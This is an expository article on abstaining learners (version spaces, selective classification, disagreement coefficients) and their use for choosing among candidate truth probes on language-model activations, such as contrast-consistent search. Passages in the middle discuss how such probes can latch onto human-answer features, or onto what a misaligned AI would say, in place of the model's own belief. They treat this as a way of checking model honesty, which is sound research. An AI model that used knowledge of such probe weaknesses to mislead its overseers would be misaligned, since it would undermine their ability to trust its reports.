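# Abstaining when hypotheses disagree: version spaces, knows-what-it-knows learning and candidate truth probes

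## Candidate truth probes, labelled examples and the option of not answering

Most machine learning aims to produce a rule that answers every question. A smaller body of theory concerns learners that may decline to answer. One family of these learners keeps every rule that fits the evidence and answers only when all those rules agree. This family has precise guarantees, and it has lately become relevant to researchers who try to tell from a language model's internal workings whether the model takes a statement to be true. The researchers' methods tend to produce several candidate readings and no sure way to pick the right one. Answering only where the candidates agree would avoid the choice, provided the guarantees carry over. Whether they do depends on a few premises, which are easiest to see in an example about fruit.

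### Learning from labelled examples

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the basic terms through the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn which papayas are tasty from their colour and softness. The newcomer tastes a sample and labels each papaya in it tasty or not tasty. A hypothesis is a fixed rule that assigns one of these labels to every possible papaya. One such rule is "tasty if the colour lies between orange and red and the flesh is neither hard nor mushy", which forms a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness. The set of all such rectangles is a hypothesis class, and the learner has to fix this class before seeing any data. The learner needs some restriction of this kind because a rule that memorises the tasted papayas and calls every other papaya bad would fit the sample perfectly but could never identify a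 new tasty one.

We assume that a probability distribution governs which papayas turn up in the market, and that each tasted papaya is an independent draw from it. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The newcomer doesn't need to know the distribution. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels the next papaya drawn from the same distribution. A problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class labels every papaya correctly, which here means that some rectangle contains all the tasty papayas and none of the bad ones.

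With both assumptions in place, a short calculation shows how many tastings are enough. Take a class of N hypotheses, and call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis matches one random label with probability at most 1 − ε, so it matches m independent labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most N bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most N·e^(−εm). To push that chance below δ, it suffices to taste

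m ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε

papayas. For a thousand rules, an error of 5% and a 1% risk of an unlucky sample, that comes to 231 tastings. For a million rules it comes to 369, because the size of the class enters only through its logarithm. Independence is what allows the multiplication. Realizability ensures that at least one rule is still standing at the end.

Realizability is often too strong an assumption. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, so no rule based on those two features is always right. Agnostic learning does not assume that any hypothesis is correct, and compares the learner with the best hypothesis in the class. If the best rectangle misclassifies a fifth of all papayas, an agnostic learner succeeds when it misclassifies at most a fifth plus ε.

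Either way, the guarantee is about an average over papayas. It is little help to a shopper holding an orange, rather firm papaya when two rectangles fit every tasting so far and only one contains this papaya. A learner that can abstain, written ⊥, may decline to answer. In some settings abstaining also gets the learner the correct label, because the shopper buys the papaya and tastes it, while in others the shopper puts it back and never finds out. A learner that always abstains never makes a mistake, so a guarantee against mistakes means little without a figure for coverage, the share of questions the learner answers.

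### Linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed training a small linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of one layer at a time without changing the network. Their networks classified images, but probes also work on text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work behind the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch misuse.

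A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, and b is a constant. The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, and the output depends only on how far x lies along that direction.

The obvious way to build a truth probe is to fit θ to statements that people have labelled true or false. Two different probes can fit those labels. One tracks what the model represents as true, and the other, a human-answer feature, tracks what a human would say is true. The labels cannot distinguish them on statements that the labellers and the model both get right. When the labellers are wrong and the model is right, the human-answer feature fits the labels better.

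### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), rests on a fact of logic: a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. For each yes/no question the researchers write two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", run both through the model and record the activations. The two texts differ in truth, but also in their last word. To take out the second difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe, whose outputs on the two texts are p⁺ and p⁻, to make the sum of two penalties small across all the pairs:

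- consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything meets this condition, so CCS adds a confidence penalty to discourage it. A probe with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 has a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 on that pair, while the probe that always outputs 0.5 has a total of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for the first probe, and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5.

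The penalties don't determine whether an output above 0.5 means yes or no. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and kept the better one, so each result used one bit of information from the labels, and no score could fall below 50%. They also described how conjunctions of statements could, in principle, identify the correct reading without labels.

On average over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label, were 67.2% correct, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The activations of one model, UnifiedQA, still contained information about the right answers when misleading prompts made its output less accurate. When a string of wrongly answered questions came before the real one, the model's direct answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS on the same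 model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Those models are long out of date, and CCS has not held up as a detector of truth in particular. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can avoid the CCS penalties by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 according to any rule, such as whether question q has an even number of letters. A probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) is perfectly consistent and confident, so it incurs no penalty. The theorem does not show whether a linear probe can express such a rule or whether training would find it, so the experiments matter more. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence to each film review giving the opinion of a character named Alice, positive or negative at random. The CCS probes then predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the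 review. In another, the prompt described only Alice's general outlook. On the questions where her outlook mattered, almost half of the probes learned her view and the rest did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) found the same dependence on the starting point in a later model, Llama-2-7b. CCS was 99% accurate on statements about cities but only 54% accurate on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and on several datasets its accuracy varied considerably between random starts. The paper attributes part of the method's success to the confidence penalty, which steers the probe towards the directions along which activations vary most. In data made of contrast pairs, truth is often one of these directions. The paper also recasts the search as an eigenvalue problem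 with an exact solution, which removes the dependence on the starting point, though some other feature may still stand out more than truth. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually does worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation.

A direction that CCS finds is therefore best treated as a candidate truth probe, meaning a function of the model's activations that behaves like a true/false judgement and that nobody has yet ruled out as the model's own belief.

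### Burns's count of the remaining bits

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, foresaw that there would be several candidates. He guessed in 2022 that language models then had a feature only for roughly what a human would say is true. A later model that had learned things no human knows might also have a feature for its own judgement of what is true, and CCS could find either one. He thought this problem was manageable and offered four hypotheses to explain why.

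The first hypothesis is that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Working out whether a statement is true helps a model predict text, and so does working out whether a human would think it true. Working out, for each statement, whether Bill Gates would agree helps very little unless the prompt asks for that. The second hypothesis is that researchers can list these features. They run a search like CCS to find one, then look for another that also scores well but is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until they find nothing new. The third hypothesis is that the model's belief is on the list. Burns argues that a good predictor, shown a series of very hard questions with correct answers, should expect the next answer to be correct too, and that it has to represent which answers are correct to use that expectation.

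The remaining step is to identify which candidate on the list is the model's belief. Each bit of information halves the set of candidates, so identifying one of n takes log₂ n bits. If the list contains only the model's belief and what a human would say, one bit is missing. Burns gave what a misaligned AI system would say as another likely candidate, and expected it to be harder to distinguish from the belief. He generally pictured one to three missing bits, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not make the situation very different. He thought narrowing the candidates to such a list might be almost the full problem, and he sketched ways to supply the last bits without human labels.

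The count is the part of the argument most open to objection. One critic gave an example in which a model stores d unrelated facts along d separate axes, so that affirming a fact gives a step of +1 along its axis and denying it gives −1. Each of the 2^d directions whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 then assigns opposite values to every statement and its negation. Picking the right direction takes d bits, one for each fact, which amounts to labelling every fact as true or false, and there is no question on which all the directions agree. Real models are unlikely to be laid out so neatly, but they might well store facts in bundles, such as the things that one political party believes and the other does not. Every way of accepting some bundles and rejecting others would again look like truth. Another participant replied that a model's parameters limit how many features it can compute. That is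 a fair point about features the model itself uses, which are the subject of Burns's first hypothesis, but CCS searches among all directions with a low penalty, whether the model uses them or not.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pose the problem of eliciting a model's latent knowledge in 2021, agreed with much of this and worried less about rival features. He argued that methods without labels work mostly when the model represents truth simply enough, and that ordinary training with labels needs nearly the same assumption. If a linear probe can pick out the truth, then answering honestly is far simpler than almost any strategy for producing answers that merely look true, and either kind of method should find the honest strategy. He therefore thought that how simply the model represents truth mattered much more than whether a method uses labels. For a model that understands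 things humans do not, he saw less reason to expect claims in ordinary language to have a very simple representation. He still put the odds of Burns's conjecture at better than even, at least for some time past human level. Burns put his own odds at 75 to 80%, an estimate that depended heavily on being able to adjust the model's prompts or training to make the conjecture true.

Burns's plan ends by choosing one candidate, which requires information that may be hard to get. The theory of abstaining learners suggests a way to do without it. Once someone has fixed which side of 0.5 means yes, each candidate probe is a hypothesis, like a rectangle on the papaya chart, and a short list of candidates is a small hypothesis class. An answer is correct here if it matches the model's belief, even if that belief is false. If the model's belief and the human-answer feature both give yes for "Are cats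 mammals?", then yes is correct, and nobody has to work out which of the two is the belief. Where they differ, the learner can abstain, but the questions where a model's belief differs from human opinion are the ones where consulting it would be most useful. This raises the question of when a learner may answer only where the candidates agree, and what that guarantees.

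## Version spaces and answering only when every surviving hypothesis agrees

A learner that answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree has to keep track of which ones remain. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a way to do this and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy. The version space is the set of hypotheses in the class that agree with every label seen so far. Each new label permanently removes the hypotheses that conflict with it.

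Take a class of four hypotheses, h1 to h4, and five yes/no questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| h2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| h3 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| h4 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose that h2 is correct on all five questions, which the learner doesn't know. The learner follows the unanimity rule: it answers a question only if every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer, and otherwise it abstains. Labels for Q2 and then Q3 arrive, and its answers change as follows:

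| Labels seen | Version space | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | h1, h2, h3, h4 | yes | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Q2 = yes | h1, h2 | yes | yes | ⊥ | ⊥ | no |
| Q2 = yes, Q3 = yes | h2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

All four hypotheses give yes for Q1, so the learner can answer it before seeing any label, and a label for Q1 would not remove any hypotheses. The label for Q2 removes h3 and h4. Both remaining hypotheses give no for Q5, so the learner can answer it without a label. The label for Q3 then removes h1, leaving only h2, so the learner can also answer Q4.

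This only works because the class leaves out most possibilities. There are 32 ways to answer five yes/no questions. If the class contained all of them, the remaining hypotheses would split evenly between yes and no on any unlabelled question, whatever the labels so far, and the learner could only repeat the labels it had been given. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an AI textbook, gives an example in which a learner predicts which articles a user will read. The hypotheses must be conjunctions, rules that require several conditions at once, and that restriction is enough to predict the user's response to an unseen article.

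In the realizable case the unanimity rule never gives a wrong answer. The proof takes two lines:

1. The correct hypothesis agrees with every label, so it is always in the version space.
2. If every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer, the correct hypothesis gives that answer too.

The proof doesn't use probability. The labels can come in any order and from any source, and the new question need not resemble the old ones. But the class must contain a correct hypothesis, and the labels must be correct. If someone mislabels Q2 as no, h3 and h4 remain. Both predict yes for Q5, so the learner answers yes, which is wrong. Mislabeling Q1 as no eliminates all four hypotheses, and the empty version space at least shows that something is wrong.

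### Coverage for a finite class

A rule that never errs may still answer almost nothing. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies how much the unanimity rule answers, calling it the "consistent selective strategy", and proves that no error-free rule has greater coverage. Suppose a competing rule answers a question on which the unanimity rule abstains. At least two hypotheses fit the sample but disagree on that question, so the competing rule's answer contradicts at least one of them. If that hypothesis were correct, the sample would have looked the same, and the competing rule would have given the same answer and been wrong. To complete the proof, the paper constructs a distribution under which both the sample and the disputed question occur with positive probability.

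The theorem compares the unanimity rule only with rules that make no errors, whatever the distribution and whichever hypothesis in the class is correct. A rule that tolerates occasional errors can answer more often.

Their second result puts a number on coverage, and for this the examples and the later questions have to be independent draws from one distribution. Let |F| be the number of hypotheses in the class and m the number of labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

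1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The proof resembles the calculation for tasting papayas, with sets of hypotheses in place of single ones. Suppose the members of a set all agree on at most a fraction 1 − ε of the questions. Any example on which they disagree contradicts at least one of them, so the whole set survives only if they agree on all m examples. As before, this happens with probability at most e^(−εm). The class has 2^|F| subsets, so the chance that at least one such set survives intact is at most 2^|F|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

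For four hypotheses, 100 examples and a 1% risk of an unlucky sample, the guaranteed coverage is 92.6%. With a thousand hypotheses and the same risk, the bound requires 13,956 examples for 95% coverage, against 231 for a learner that always answers and may be wrong 5% of the time. With a million hypotheses it requires about 13.9 million, because the requirement grows almost in proportion to the size of the class rather than to its logarithm. A learner that always answers can pick any surviving hypothesis and needs only that one to be nearly right, while the unanimity rule guarantees high coverage only once the examples have ruled out nearly every dissenting hypothesis.

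El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that this loss of coverage is real for some classes. Suppose a ring is in one of n drawers, and each hypothesis places it in a different drawer. Opening an empty drawer removes one hypothesis. Until the ring is found, the remaining hypotheses disagree about every unopened drawer as long as there are at least two, so the learner must abstain on all of them. A learner that always answered "no ring here" would be wrong about only one drawer. In the formal version, most examples fall on an extra question to which every hypothesis gives the same answer, so random sampling seldom opens a new drawer. With a thousand hypotheses and a thousand examples, there is at least one chance in four that coverage is no more than about 87.5%. The general bound guarantees coverage of at least 30.5%, with the same one-in-four chance of failure. In both cases the share of abstentions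 grows in proportion to |F|/m, the number of hypotheses divided by the number of examples, so the general bound is tight up to a constant factor.

Some classes are easier than the drawers, even at the same size. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, showed that the smallest achievable abstention rate, on average and in the worst case, depends on the class's star number. This is the size of the largest set of questions for which some hypothesis in the class can have its answer to any one question changed, with its other answers in the set kept the same, and still match a hypothesis in the class. After n examples, the rate is at most the star number divided by n + 1, and this bound is tight to within a factor of about 5.4 when the star number is at most n + 1.

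### Linear classifiers

The bound for finite classes doesn't help with linear classifiers, because there are infinitely many of them. A linear classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions. A linear probe becomes a linear classifier when we treat outputs above 0.5 as yes.

The surviving hypotheses still agree on many points. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) give the example of a new point inside the convex hull of the positive examples, the shape that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. A flat boundary cannot separate this point from all the positive examples, so every linear classifier that fits the data labels it positive. In d dimensions, some d + 1 of the positive examples are always enough to show this. Those examples are a proof for anyone who accepts that the labels are right and that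 the correct classifier is linear. Some classes need longer proofs. Proving that the ring is in the last unopened drawer, for instance, takes all n − 1 empty drawers.

How often the rule answers depends on how many new points fall inside such regions, and El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which none do. They placed two circular arcs in the plane, bulging towards each other, with a straight line between them as the correct classifier. Examples and new points are drawn uniformly from the arcs. Because the arcs bulge, a line can cut off any new point alone and leave every labelled example on its proper side. One classifier that fits the data therefore puts the new point with its own arc, and another puts it with the opposite arc. Coverage is exactly zero, however many examples the learner has seen.

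Ordinary learning from this distribution is easy, since any line that separates a large sample is almost always right on new points. Ordinary learning is governed by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, which is three for lines in the plane. A finite VC dimension guarantees a low error rate, but the arcs show that it doesn't guarantee any coverage for a learner that must never err.

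On the arcs every point is a corner of the convex hull. Gaussian distributions, the bell curves of several dimensions, behave very differently. When m points come from a Gaussian in d dimensions, the expected number of corners grows only like (log m)^(d−1), and most points lie in the interior. An example can affect the version space only if it is a corner of the hull of its own label, because the labels of the corners already imply the labels of the points inside. A small part of the sample therefore determines the whole version space, and El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that coverage is high whenever that part is small enough compared with m. For any mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians, with a linear correct classifier, coverage is with probability 1 − δ at least

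1 − O( (log m)^(d²) / (m · δ^((d+3)/2)) )

where O(·) hides a constant factor. In any fixed dimension this tends to full coverage as m grows, but the exponent d² makes the convergence slow. Leave out δ and the constant, and take natural logarithms. In two dimensions a million examples bring the fraction down to 0.036. In three dimensions the fraction at a million examples is about 18,000, so the bound guarantees nothing, and it stays above one until m reaches about 25 trillion. The rule may do much better than the bound, but the bound itself offers no help with the activations of a language model, which have thousands of dimensions.

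### Running the rule without listing the hypotheses

With four hypotheses, a learner can consult each of them in turn. For linear classifiers El-Yaniv and Wiener replace the list with two tests on each new point x:

1. Add x to the labelled examples with the label yes, and check whether some linear classifier fits them all.
2. Do the same with the label no.

If both sets are separable, two classifiers in the version space disagree about x, and the learner abstains. If only one set is separable, every classifier in the version space gives x the label it has in that set, and the learner answers with that label. In the realizable case, at least one set is separable.

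On a number line, a linear classifier is a cut with yes on one side and no on the other. Suppose 1 is labeled no, and 3 and 5 are labeled yes. To label 4 as no, a classifier would need 3 and 5 on one side of the cut and 4 on the other, which is impossible, so the learner answers yes. For 2, the cut could lie at 1.5, which would make the label yes, or at 2.5, which would make it no, so the learner abstains.

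The learner has to keep the training examples and run both tests for each question, but the tests are fast. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite a method whose worst-case time is proportional to m·r³, where r is at most the smaller of m and d + 1. In high dimensions, coverage can fall to zero. If there are no more examples than dimensions, and the points have no special alignment, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of the examples and one new point, so both tests succeed and the learner abstains on every new point.

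*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) avoids this by restricting the class differently. The method represents each image by a neural network's activations and considers classifiers that take those activations as input. The margin of a label at a point is its score minus the best score of any other label. The class contains every classifier whose margins change by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance and whose margin for the correct label reaches a stated level at each labelled example. Suppose "cat" has a margin of at least 2 at a labelled example, and L is 1. The margin of "dog" is then at most −2 at that example and at most −0.5 at a point 1.5 away, so no classifier in the class can label the second point a dog. The method answers when this reasoning eliminates every label but one.

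In experiments on two standard image collections, the method gave answers for a non-trivial share of the images after seeing only a small number of labels. Its calculations are cautious, so it can abstain even when all the classifiers agree. Khosravani states that the method certifies agreement within the class, and that the agreed answer is guaranteed to be correct only under further conditions. He also proves that adding the method's own answers as labels leaves the version space unchanged, because every hypothesis in it already gives those answers, as with Q1 in the table.

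### Rules that look similar

Several common ways of deciding when to abstain, the simplest of which is majority voting, resemble the unanimity rule without sharing its guarantee. Before any labels arrive, three of the four hypotheses in the table answer yes to Q4, but h2, the correct hypothesis, answers no. Requiring a larger majority would make such errors rarer only if the correct hypothesis were more likely to be in the majority, and realizability doesn't imply that.

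El-Yaniv and Wiener discuss a 2004 method by Freund, Mansour and Schapire that takes a weighted vote of all the hypotheses and abstains when the vote is close to a tie. Each hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its errors on the training data. The method's guarantee doesn't require any hypothesis to be correct, but it allows errors at up to about twice the rate of the best hypothesis, plus a term that shrinks with more data.

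In practice, most classifiers abstain when their confidence is low. For a linear classifier, confidence usually means distance from the boundary. Suppose a learner has one example labelled no at 0 and one labelled yes at 10, and puts its cut halfway, at 5. The point 9 is four units from the cut, so the classifier is fairly confident that it is a yes, but a cut at 9.5 fits the data equally well and makes it a no. If the two examples are instead at 4.9 and 5.1, the halfway cut is still at 5 and the point 5.2 is only 0.2 away from it, yet every cut that fits the data makes it a yes. A learner that answered only at distances above one unit would answer at 9, where the cuts that fit the data disagree, and abstain at 5.2, where they all agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener improved this confidence rule for linear classifiers by letting it abstain only on points where the classifiers that fit the data disagree.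 This restriction can't add errors in the realizable case, because there the classifier is always right on the other points.

An ensemble comes closer. A researcher trains several models from different random starts and answers only if all of them agree. Models that fit all the labels belong to the version space, but they are only a sample of it. Before any labels arrive, an ensemble of h1, h3 and h4 agrees on the wrong answer to Q4. The proof requires the correct hypothesis to be among those consulted, and training more models helps only if training can produce it. Running contrast-consistent search from many random starts gives such a sample. If every run finds human-answer features, the probes may all agree and still differ from the model's belief.

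### Reliable and useful learning

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, introduced the formal study of learners that may abstain but must not err. They call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces answers yes only when yes is correct and no only when no is correct. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of the questions, whatever their distribution and whichever hypothesis in the class is correct. The algorithm must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

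Rivest and Sloan needed reliability because they wanted to teach complicated rules in stages. Their example is the definition of a dependent in American tax law, which combines conditions on support, income, age and family relationship. A teacher first gives examples of a simple part, such as "under 19 or in college", and later parts build on earlier ones. In the later lessons the learner has to work out the values of the earlier parts for itself, and any mistakes would corrupt what it learns next. Their learner therefore keeps a list of every simple formula that fits the examples for each part. It uses an example in a later lesson only if, for each earlier part, all the formulas on the list give the same value for that example.

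The finished program outputs "I don't know" in rare cases, such as a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. The lists show which part of the definition caused the doubt. To keep these cases rare, Rivest and Sloan divide the permitted share ε by both the number of candidate formulas and the number of lessons. The sample size therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's later bound. Burns planned to choose one candidate, but Rivest and Sloan thought that keeping them all was the philosophically correct way to do induction, since a counterexample to the favourite theory may always turn up.

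Later papers use several names for the same framework. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) equates it with El-Yaniv and Wiener's "perfect selective classification" and with what Kane, Lovett, Moran and Zhang call confident learning.

Early results on how many examples it needs were discouraging. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no finite number of examples is enough for rectangles, the class in the papaya example. Suppose that, on the chart of colour against softness, one kind of papaya at the bottom left corner is tasty, and all the others are bad and lie on a line from the top left to the bottom right. Take a new papaya on the line. The rectangle with the tasty papaya and the new one at opposite corners contains no other point of the line, so it fits every label so far. A tiny rectangle around the tasty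 papaya also fits them but leaves the new one out. The surviving rectangles therefore disagree about every new papaya on the line, however many the shopper has tasted.

Kivinen also proved that monotone monomials, rules that give yes exactly when every feature on some list is present, need more than polynomially many examples. Suppose there are 20 features, every question has exactly ten of them, and the correct rule requires all 20, so the correct answer is always no. For any new question, the rule that requires exactly its ten features gives yes there and no on every other question. The surviving rules therefore disagree on each of the 184,756 possible questions until the learner has seen its label. A learner that may be wrong 5% of the time needs 370 examples for the same class, with a 1% risk that an unlucky sample makes it do worse.

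These are worst cases, but Kivinen found that the number of examples needed remains high even when they come from a uniform distribution. Much of this requirement comes from forbidding errors altogether. Jiang shows that for both rectangles and monotone monomials, the number becomes polynomial in the number of dimensions or features once an error has a fixed, finite penalty. Letting the learner ask for more than labels can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) recounts that Kane and colleagues used richer questions to give an efficient error-free method for linear classifiers in two dimensions, and that later work extended it to higher dimensions under assumptions about the distribution. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) studies one such question, which asks the learner's source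 of labels to compare two examples.

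## The disagreement region and how fast it shrinks

The unanimity rule's coverage depends on where the surviving hypotheses make their mistakes. Suppose a hundred wrong hypotheses survive alongside the correct one, and each is wrong on 1% of questions. The learner abstains on 1% of questions if they all err on the same 1%, but on every question if each errs on a different 1%, even though any single survivor would be right on at least 99% of questions. The drawers and the two facing arcs gave poor coverage because the mistakes were scattered in this way. The disagreement coefficient measures how bad the scattering can get for a particular distribution of questions, and the star number measures how bad it can get for the worst possible distribution.

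### Distance, balls and the disagreement coefficient

The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they answer a random question differently:

d(h, h′) = P(h(x) ≠ h′(x))

The correct hypothesis is written h\*. In the realizable case, the distance of a hypothesis from h\* is its error. The ball B(h\*, r) contains every hypothesis in the class within distance r of h\*. The disagreement region of a set of hypotheses V, written DIS(V), is the set of questions on which at least two members of V differ. If V is the version space, these are the disputed questions, on which the unanimity rule abstains, so its abstention rate is P(DIS(V)) and its coverage is 1 − P(DIS(V)).

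The disagreement coefficient, which the learning theorist Steve Hanneke proposed in 2007, compares the size of this region with the radius of the ball:

θ = sup over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r

Here sup stands for supremum, the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. By convention θ is at least 1.

For an example, take the four hypotheses from the earlier table, with h2 correct and all five questions equally likely. Hypothesis h1 differs from h2 on Q3 and Q4, h4 differs from it on Q2, Q4 and Q5, and h3 differs from it on every question except Q1. As the radius grows, the ball takes in one hypothesis after another:

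| Radius r | Hypotheses in the ball | Disputed questions | P(DIS) | P(DIS) / r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | h2, h1 | Q3, Q4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | h2, h1, h4 | Q2, Q3, Q4, Q5 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | all four | Q2, Q3, Q4, Q5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The largest ratio is 4/3, so θ = 4/3. If h1 were correct instead, θ would be 2, because h2 and h3 both lie at distance 0.4 from h1 and differ from it on separate pairs of questions.

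The coefficient is useful because it turns a bound on error into a bound on abstention. If every surviving hypothesis has error at most r, the whole version space lies inside the ball B(h\*, r). Any two survivors that differ on a question are then two members of the ball that differ on it, so

P(DIS(V)) ≤ P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) ≤ θ·r

The value of r comes from the papaya-tasting calculation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N hypotheses that survives m random examples has error at most ln(N/δ)/m, so the abstention rate is at most θ·ln(N/δ)/m. When N = 1,000, θ = 2 and δ = 0.01, this bound guarantees 95% coverage after 461 examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound for finite classes, which does not depend on θ, requires 13,956. But if θ is 999, the bound that uses θ requires about 230,000 examples, so El-Yaniv and Wiener's is much better.

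### The coefficient in simple cases

The simplest infinite class consists of thresholds on a line. Each hypothesis has a cut and gives yes to everything from the cut upwards. Suppose questions are uniform on [0, 1] and the true cut is at 0.6. The hypotheses with error at most 0.05 have cuts between 0.55 and 0.65, so the disagreement region has probability 0.1, twice the radius. For any small radius r, the cut can move by r in either direction, so the region has probability 2r and the disagreement coefficient θ is 2. *Active Learning* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010) shows that the coefficient is at most 2 for every other distribution too.

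For intervals, where a hypothesis gives yes between two endpoints and no elsewhere, the coefficient θ depends on which interval is correct. Let questions again be uniform on [0, 1] and let the true interval have width w. An interval with error below w must overlap the true one, so it can differ only near the two endpoints. When r is below w, each endpoint can move by at most r in either direction, so the disagreement region has probability at most 4r. Once r reaches w, the ball also contains intervals that don't overlap the true one. A single-point interval has error w wherever the point lies, so the hypotheses disagree on every question and the ratio is 1/w at r = w. If the endpoints have some room on either side, θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w. It is 4 for width 0.5 and 100 for width 0.01.

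The figure of 100 is the average number of examples the learner needs to get its first yes when w = 0.01. Until an example falls inside the true interval, every label is no and the learner can't rule out a tiny interval around any unlabelled point. If the true interval is empty, no example is ever labelled yes, so the region never shrinks and θ is infinite. Hanneke's *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) illustrates the same failure with rectangles in the plane.

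For linear separators, θ grows with the number of dimensions. When the boundaries pass through the origin and questions are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, two separators disagree on a share of the sphere equal to the angle between their boundaries divided by π. The ball of radius r contains the separators tilted by at most πr from the true one, and the points on which any of them disagree form a band around the true boundary, like the tropics around the equator. In many dimensions most of a sphere lies close to any equator, at a typical distance of about 1/√d, so even a thin band contains many points. For small r the band's probability is about √(2πd)·r, which makes θ about 2.5√d. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, cite Hanneke's proof that the exact value is within a factor of four of π√d. With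 4,096 dimensions θ is about 160, so if every surviving separator were wrong on at most 0.1% of questions, the learner might still abstain on 16%.

That result needs the uniform distribution. On the facing arcs, a line can cut off any small piece of an arc at the cost of a small error, so for any point, every ball contains lines that classify it differently, and θ is infinite. The arcs are a special case because all the probability lies on two curves. Wiener and colleagues report a general theorem that, for linear separators, the disagreement region's probability tends to zero with the radius if the questions have a probability density over the whole space. The rate depends on the density and the correct separator.

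For a finite class of K hypotheses there is a bound that holds for any distribution. Let D(h) be the set of questions on which h differs from h\*. If two hypotheses in the ball differ on a question, at least one of them differs from h\* there, so the disagreement region of the ball is the union of the sets D(h) for the wrong hypotheses in it. There are at most K − 1 of these sets and each has probability at most r. The probability of a union is at most the sum of the probabilities, so

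P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) ≤ (K − 1)·r

and θ ≤ K − 1. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz state the bound as K, but h\* does not differ from itself and needn't count. The bound is exact if each wrong hypothesis errs on a single question of its own and these questions are equally likely. In general, the abstention rate lies between the largest error among the survivors and the sum of their errors. If the three wrong hypotheses left on a list have errors of 1%, 2% and 4%, the learner abstains on between 4% and 7% of questions.

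### Requesting labels only for disputed questions

So far the learner has received a label for every example, whether it needed one or not. In active learning it chooses which labels to request. Hanneke's survey gives the example of sorting web pages into news and other pages. A program can collect millions of pages quickly, but a person has to read a page to label it. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published a simple method for such cases in 1994. Their algorithm goes through unlabelled questions in order:

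1. Check whether the surviving hypotheses disagree on the next question.
2. If they do, request its label and remove the hypotheses that the label contradicts.
3. If they all agree, move on without a label.

In the realizable case, skipping a question loses no information, because its label would remove none of the surviving hypotheses, as with Q1 in the earlier table. After m questions, the algorithm therefore has the same version space as if it had seen all m labels. Like the unanimity rule's guarantee, this depends on the labels being correct.

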